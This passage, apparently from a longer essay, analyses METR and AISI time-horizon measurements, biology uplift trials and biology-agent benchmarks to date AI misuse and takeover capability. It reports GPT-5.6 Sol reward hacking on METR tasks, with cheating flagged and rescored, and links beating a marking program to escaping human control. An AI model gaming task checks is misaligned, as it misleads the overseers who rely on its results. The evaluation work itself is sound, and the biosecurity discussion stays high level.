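METR's original suite gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Because METR reads both figures off one fitted curve, they are enough to recover the slope:

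β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

The odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>. For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes, that is

(289/480)<sup>0.585</sup> ≈ 0.74, so *P* ≈ 0.74/1.74 ≈ 43%.

With this slope, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve predicts a 72% chance of success on a one-hour task, 22% on a 40-hour task and 11% on a 160-hour task. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so there is no data to test the 160-hour prediction.

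A 43% chance on eight-hour tasks is an average, and the chance can be much higher or lower for a particular task. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kind of task they have could therefore predict the result much better than they could from the curve.

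The answer also depends on the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is then 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 289 minutes, this gives a 32% chance of success on the eight-hour task instead of 43%, and an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27. Both curves are set to 50% at 289 minutes, so the choice between them matters most for high reliability or very long tasks.

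### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty marking, or were easy to pass by cheating. The table shows 50% horizons on both suites, with 95% confidence intervals for the larger one.

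| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
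| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made in March 2026. The figures above it come from the January announcement, before the correction. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. It was the last model METR added to the chart, in May 2026.

Changing the tasks raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for GPT-4 by 35%. Both changes are within METR's original confidence intervals, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper.

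### Why the doubling times disagree

Quoted doubling times for METR's data range from about three to seven months, and most are correct for the period and task suite they cover.

| Data | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, original suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, original suite | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
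| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, original suite | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI's estimate from METR's 80% horizons | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7 times |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the starting date. Horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, so a line fitted to the whole period averages slow and fast growth. The task suite also matters, since the newer one gives a shorter doubling time whether the fit starts in 2023 or 2024.

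AISI's estimate is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it starts later than the 89-day estimate but shows slower growth. It comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used METR's results for models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only slightly, to four months. AISI's use of 80% horizons may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that 2024 was an unusually fast year on METR's scale. On the newer suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 110 days.

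Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2024 may come from the scale used to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They found that this pattern holds over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that flat region in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's.

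METR's March correction made less difference to the trend. It lowered the newest models' time horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days. Four months is a better estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 than 89 days, because it leaves out the jump through the easy region and includes later models.

Doubling times are also more reliable than the horizons they come from. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the tasks at some length happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the slope of the trend will hardly change. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of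 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. Counting the attempts that people failed, which METR leaves out when it averages their times, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and bias the estimated doubling time.

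### Too few long tasks

The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR timed people on only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates, partly because long tasks are expensive to time and partly because people often fail them. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite have no valid human time.

In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated how noisy its task lengths are. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed as 20 hours long may take 8 or 50. The errors matter most at the top of the range, because the longest listed times are more likely to be too high than too low, which would make the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

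METR's fitting program also penalized steep curves until 3 March 2026, which made every curve slightly too shallow. When a model passes most of the tasks in the suite, the data lie mainly on the upper part of the curve, and the 50% point is near or beyond the longest tasks. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened the strongest models' horizons. It tended to shorten those of weak models. The 43% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a curve fitted with this penalty, so it is probably a little high.

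METR also found that failures on trivial tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. The curve predicts near-certain success on a two-minute task, so even a few failures there fit badly, and the program flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which is closer to what one would expect from a more reliable model.

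METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several other ways:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

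The private tasks give a shorter horizon mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public eight-hour machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. It also warns against reading too much into the noise adjustments, which are very uncertain.

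The longest horizon in the table is 2.2 times the shortest, a little more than one doubling. At four months per doubling, the choice of analysis moves Opus 4.6 by nearly five months along the trend. That is acceptable for a trend that covers several years, but it is a large shift when the question is whether misuse capability and takeover capability arrived six months apart.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

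Agents sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In each evaluation, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, has several people review them, and changes the scores where necessary.

The 50% horizon estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended most on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

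The estimates are so far apart partly because Sol was near the limit of the suite. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, a model that completed 55% of eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of 11 hours, while one that completed 78% would have a horizon of 70 hours, and one that completed 89% about 285 hours. These percentages are only illustrative, but a moderate change in success on the longest tasks can multiply the horizon by 25, which is between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

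It isn't obvious which way of counting is right. An agent that gets around the marking program has shown some skill, perhaps one that matters for escaping human control, but it hasn't shown that it could do the work the task was designed to test. The lowest figure is probably the best measure of how much useful work an agent can do. Even that estimate might be too low, because an agent that cheated might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

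### AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks

AISI measures time horizons for cybersecurity using self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results for different models are comparable. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

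In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

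It is hard to tell because the cyber suite also has too few difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

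The limit keeps the scale usable but understates what the models can do. AISI considers 2.5 million tokens relatively low and allows up to 100 million in its larger simulated networks. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit may also understate their lead over older ones.

AISI's cyber trend agrees fairly well with the 4.2-month doubling time it estimated from METR's data. The two organisations chose their tasks and timed their experts separately, so the agreement is some evidence that the rate isn't specific to METR's suite. However, they tested many of the same models. Both suites also stopped producing clear results at Mythos Preview, so neither can show whether growth has sped up since then.

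### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Its testers start with no knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would be much faster. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times and were worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times.

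Agents also do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources, a changing environment or no clear feedback. Kwa and colleagues scored each task on 16 such features and found that performance had improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. Messiness therefore seems to lower the horizon within METR's suite without slowing its growth, but the suite contains no task as messy as running a company or a long laboratory project.

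OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives a more direct comparison, using company records to estimate how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

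Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview reaches that success rate at about four hours. Naam also says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

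OpenAI's figures can support both a fast trend and a slow one. A rough fit of METR's curve through the two success rates for March, with each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October figures give about 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's recent trend. But the October curve is shallower, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The slow trend is less certain than the fast one because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons lie well below the range of the data.

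The difference in levels is less surprising than Naam suggests. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own staff, and if outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long, then a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale, a range that includes the four hours for Mythos Preview. But unfamiliarity with the project can't explain all of his comparisons. When he extrapolates METR's scale to newer models using their scores on other benchmarks, he gets horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

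METR has since changed what it measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models, chosen for their relevance to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

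These results matter for takeover capability because an AI trying to gain control would often have to choose between plans without a quick way to check which was working. If judgement lags far behind coding, a horizon measured on software tasks will make takeover capability look closer than it is. However, the tests METR describes are about research, and a model that can't design a useful evaluation might still be good enough at deception or cyberattacks to cause serious trouble.

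## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A time horizon describes what an agent can do alone, while misuse capability depends on what a person can do with a model's help. A model might be able to work out how to fix a failed experiment but explain it poorly, or its user might not know what to ask. Premise 1, that weapons help is mostly knowledge, assumes that these problems are small.

Researchers test the assumption with uplift trials. Published trials show large gains on written work but no clear gain in the laboratory. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models.

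### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. Both groups can search the internet, but only one can also use AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, and scorers judge the results, ideally without knowing who was in which group.

Without random assignment, the most motivated people might choose the AI, and their success might come more from effort than from the model. The internet-only group matters because a search engine already gives a would-be attacker a lot of information.

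Trials usually report a ratio. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the success rate with AI and *p*<sub>I</sub> the rate with the internet alone, then

risk ratio = *p*<sub>A</sub> / *p*<sub>I</sub>

odds ratio = [*p*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)] / [*p*<sub>I</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>I</sub>)]

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare. If success rises from 5% to 10%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.1. If it rises from 40% to 80%, the risk ratio is still 2 but the odds ratio is 6. The best-known results for written work are odds ratios, so they sound larger than the underlying change in success rates.

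### Written and computer-based work

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices hard problems from eight sets of questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

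Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

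Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the same molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The novices failed to get much of the models' knowledge into their answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices with models also judged their own answers poorly, and were right only about 45% of the time when they claimed to be completely certain.

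The written test results come from ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes some of the noise, but the sample is still small. The other 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each. On a long virology task, models gave no advantage (53.4% against 58.2% for the internet group), probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right information.

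In an AISI study closer to the worrying case, non-experts wrote a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The practical effect depends on the underlying success rates, which AISI doesn't give. If 10% of people could do it with the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies 34% with a model. If 40% could, it implies 76%. The result covers only the written protocol, not whether its author could have carried it out.

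Anthropic ran a trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists planned for a catastrophic biological scenario, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with the model earned 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The judges considered no plan fully viable. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail at one essential step, so the higher scores show that the model improved the plans but not that it made any of them work.

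### In the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet succeeded, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1.

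If o1 had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The paper's figures for the second attempt are inconsistent. It reports one more success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

The observations of how people used the model are more useful. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with audio and video, but its instructions kept referring to a red button that the machines didn't have. o1 didn't have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how AI helps people, because people and settings vary too much for formal significance tests.

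*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the full design of a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site hoped would be large enough to give a statistical answer. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a well-equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

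The main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks, which stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial can't replicate by itself and is easier to make than influenza. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
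| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group finished all three core tasks, and four in the AI group did. This surprised most people who had made predictions. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

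### What the null result rules out

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In this trial, the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine finishers in the AI group instead of five. Because the trial would miss an effect of that size about two times in three, its result can't rule one out.

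The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than the outcome they had registered in advance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

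The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough calculation from the finishers in each group puts the completion rate with AI between 10 percentage points lower and 7 points higher than without it. In the GovAI report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, proposed a threshold of concern, which is met if AI lets an extra 10% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. The mid-2025 models probably fell short of a 10-point gain even on the trial's easier virus.

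### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The trial could support Olvera's view that people can't learn laboratory skills from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual techniques by watching them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped.

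But a November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that many participants failed before manual skill mattered. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with a choice of parts and method that people can make entirely on a computer. Sixty of the 77 participants got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, though many of those 56 had ordered several options that happened to include the right one. According to the notebooks, only 29 participants used a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

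If 56 people planned the task correctly, about one in five of them managed to carry it out. If only 29 did, the share is 41%. Even on the second count, most failed in the lab, but 31 of the 60 participants had already gone wrong in the planning, often after incorrect advice from a model. Novices are badly placed to notice such errors. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

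In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people have lumped very different skills together. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without it, learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of students already have, including thousands of high-schoolers in synthetic biology competitions.

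The trial supports part of this. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor, yet 55% managed it with only the internet. But the students whom Jia and colleagues cite mostly learned from teachers, which a lone attacker wouldn't have. Participants in the trial had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, after which about 6% could do all three core tasks. That result fits both "weeks to months" and the view that the last steps are hard. A longer trial would distinguish between the two better than more debate about what counts as tacit knowledge.

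The reanalysis is the stronger reply to the objection about hands-on skill because it relies on what participants did. Hands-on skill is still one of several barriers, but a better model could remove some of the others.

### Old models and untrained users

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped much worse with badly written questions. Both improvements should help novices in particular. Results on written tasks also favour newer models. In 2024, studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain when people used AI to plan biological attacks in writing. The trials by Zhang and colleagues, AISI and Anthropic all found large gains on written work, but their designs differ too much to give a rate of progress.

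The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says that trials like this one measure a model's abilities and its users' skill together, so they may understate what a practised user would achieve. He adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

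In the cell-growing task, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success, which suggests that poor use does not fully explain the results. By contrast, AISI's internal laboratory studies found that people who consulted the model more succeeded more often. AISI has published few details of these studies, so it is hard to tell why the findings differ.

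The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain equipment or materials, hide what they were doing, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. These omissions probably affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison between the groups, unless AI is especially good or bad at the missing parts.

Repeating the trial with current models would settle much of this, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating it. As of 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Tests of the models alone have progressed faster. On the same day, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which presents a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The benchmark scores how well agents interpret experimental data and involves no novices.

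### Novices or trained biologists

Novices may be the wrong group to study, because a trained biologist might gain more from the same model. A biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask a better follow-up question and handle the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also points to experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

There is little evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's trials, PhD-level biologists wrote clearly better plans with a model's help. Neither company's trials included a novice group for comparison. All of these trials tested written work,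 and no published trial seems to have measured how much a model helps trained biologists in the lab.

Righetti thinks such trials are essential and that researchers should start piloting them now. These trials will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Dual-use research with capable people also needs closer oversight.

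Righetti's own risk model still gives a reason to keep watching novices, because there are so many of them. He assumes that about 150,000 people have PhDs in wet-lab biology and 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In the scenario where AI crosses his threshold, the share who could make the virus rises from 20% to 40% among the PhDs, which is 30,000 more people, and from 1% to 11% among the graduates, which is 2 million more. He assumes that a PhD biologist is about five times as likely to try as a graduate with AI, but that offsets only a small part of the 67-fold difference between those increases.

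With the other groups included, the modeled yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% before the threshold to 1.0% after it. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the model is better for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting attacks. It also covers only individuals and very small groups. If AI could also help people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, and trained people are the most likely to use that help.

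The two positions are compatible if they are about different times. Trained biologists need the least extra help, so AI could become dangerous in their hands first. The larger increase in risk would come later, when AI became useful to millions of graduates.

### The date of misuse capability

The date of *t*<sub>M</sub> depends considerably on which of those moments counts. If misuse capability means a large gain for novices in the laboratory, the models of summer 2025 probably didn't have it. That would put *t*<sub>M</sub> at least a year and a half later than written tests suggest, since models first outscored AISI's biologists on those tests in early 2024. If the date of takeover capability stays the same, the gap shrinks by the same amount.

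After learning the trial's result, the forecasters in the survey expected 7% of an AI group to finish all three core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed near 6.6%, even the 2030 figure would be well short of a 10-point gain, so misuse capability on that definition would arrive after 2030. This timing is uncertain because the same forecasters had badly overestimated the first trial's result, and they made their new forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how far the models' advice had improved. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

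If *t*<sub>M</sub> is defined as the date when AI gives trained biologists a large gain, it could already have passed. The Mythos Preview trial is the best evidence for a date around the spring of 2026, though the plans produced in the trial were not fully viable and nobody tried to carry them out. Until someone runs a trial with experts in a laboratory, that date is a guess, and the true one could be earlier or later.

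Trial results will also tend to come late. The eight-week trial tested o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, but the results weren't published until February 2026. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow almost sixfold in the ten months between o3's release and the published results. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months. He says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise one rather than money, since the first trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench question set.

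## Agents that carry out biology tasks

In the published laboratory trials, people did the work with advice from models. An agent could do at least the computer-based parts of that work itself. Tests of biology agents measure weapons-relevant expertise and autonomy together, because an agent has to know which steps to take and complete them in order.

### Three short tasks in ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. The first is to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. The second is to program a robot that handles small volumes of liquid. The third is a dual-use design problem with no published method. The models could write and run code, and automatic checks gave partial credit for each requirement an answer met. Each model attempted each task ten times.

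The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, also paid biologists to attempt the tasks without AI. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. The table shows average scores out of 1, excluding attempts that a model refused.

| Test-taker | DNA design | Dual-use design | Robot program |
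|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
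| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on every task. On the dual-use task, this can apply only to the four models that answered it.

The median expert also did much worse than the averages suggest. Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 on DNA design put it at the 58th percentile, ahead of seven of the twelve experts, so the other five must have scored about 0.75 or more. Since the twelve experts averaged 0.33, the seven weakest shared only about

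12 × 0.33 − 5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.2 points

between them. The same reasoning for the dual-use task implies that six of the thirteen experts scored 0.39 or higher and the other seven scored close to zero. Beating the median expert on these two tasks therefore means beating someone who got almost nowhere. The experts who did make progress scored in about the same range as the models. It would be more accurate to say that the models matched the experts who could do the tasks at all.

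The experts struggled partly because of the programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced people most consistently at coding. A biologist designing DNA would normally use a purpose-built program or work by hand rather than write code from scratch. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the experts would have done better on later tasks if they had received feedback on the earlier ones.

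Models did worst, and experts were most competitive, on the one task of the three that has no published method. SecureBio suggests that this task may be the most informative about biosecurity, partly because it depends less on coding speed. The other two use well-documented techniques, so a model can do well by applying what it learned in pretraining.

### Running the programs on a real robot

In June 2025 the researchers checked whether robot programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini worked outside a simulator. They gave the model the instructions for a commercial laboratory kit, the locations of the materials, and webcam photographs of the robot. A person loaded each program and, if it failed to start, passed the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the fault on the first try. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs joined the DNA correctly.

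Three successes are too few to establish a reliable rate. A method that worked only 40% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. But the model did better on the real robot than in the benchmark, probably because it hadn't always checked its programs in the simulator. A person who only relayed error messages made up for that.

This experiment bears on Olvera's objection that laboratory work depends on people's manual skill, because a robot performed one routine step and the model, rather than a person, programmed it. A person still set up the equipment and supplied the materials, and SecureBio describes the three tasks as a narrow slice of what someone would need to do to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and in a laboratory remains a significant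 constraint.

### Plasmids and specialised design tools

AISI tested a longer series of steps by asking agents to design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The agent had to identify the right sequences, retrieve them from online databases, and combine them into one correctly formatted file. AISI supplied the database references in the easier version, but in the harder one the agent received only a general description and had to work out what to look for.

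By 2025 models could do the retrieval even in the harder version, but they still struggled to produce a complete plasmid, sometimes because they joined sequences in the wrong order. AISI nonetheless thinks AI help might cut this kind of work from weeks to days. The high scores on DNA design in ABC-Bench don't show that newer models no longer struggle to produce a complete plasmid, because that benchmark tests a single stage of design, while AISI's test requires the agent to carry its own results from one stage to the next.

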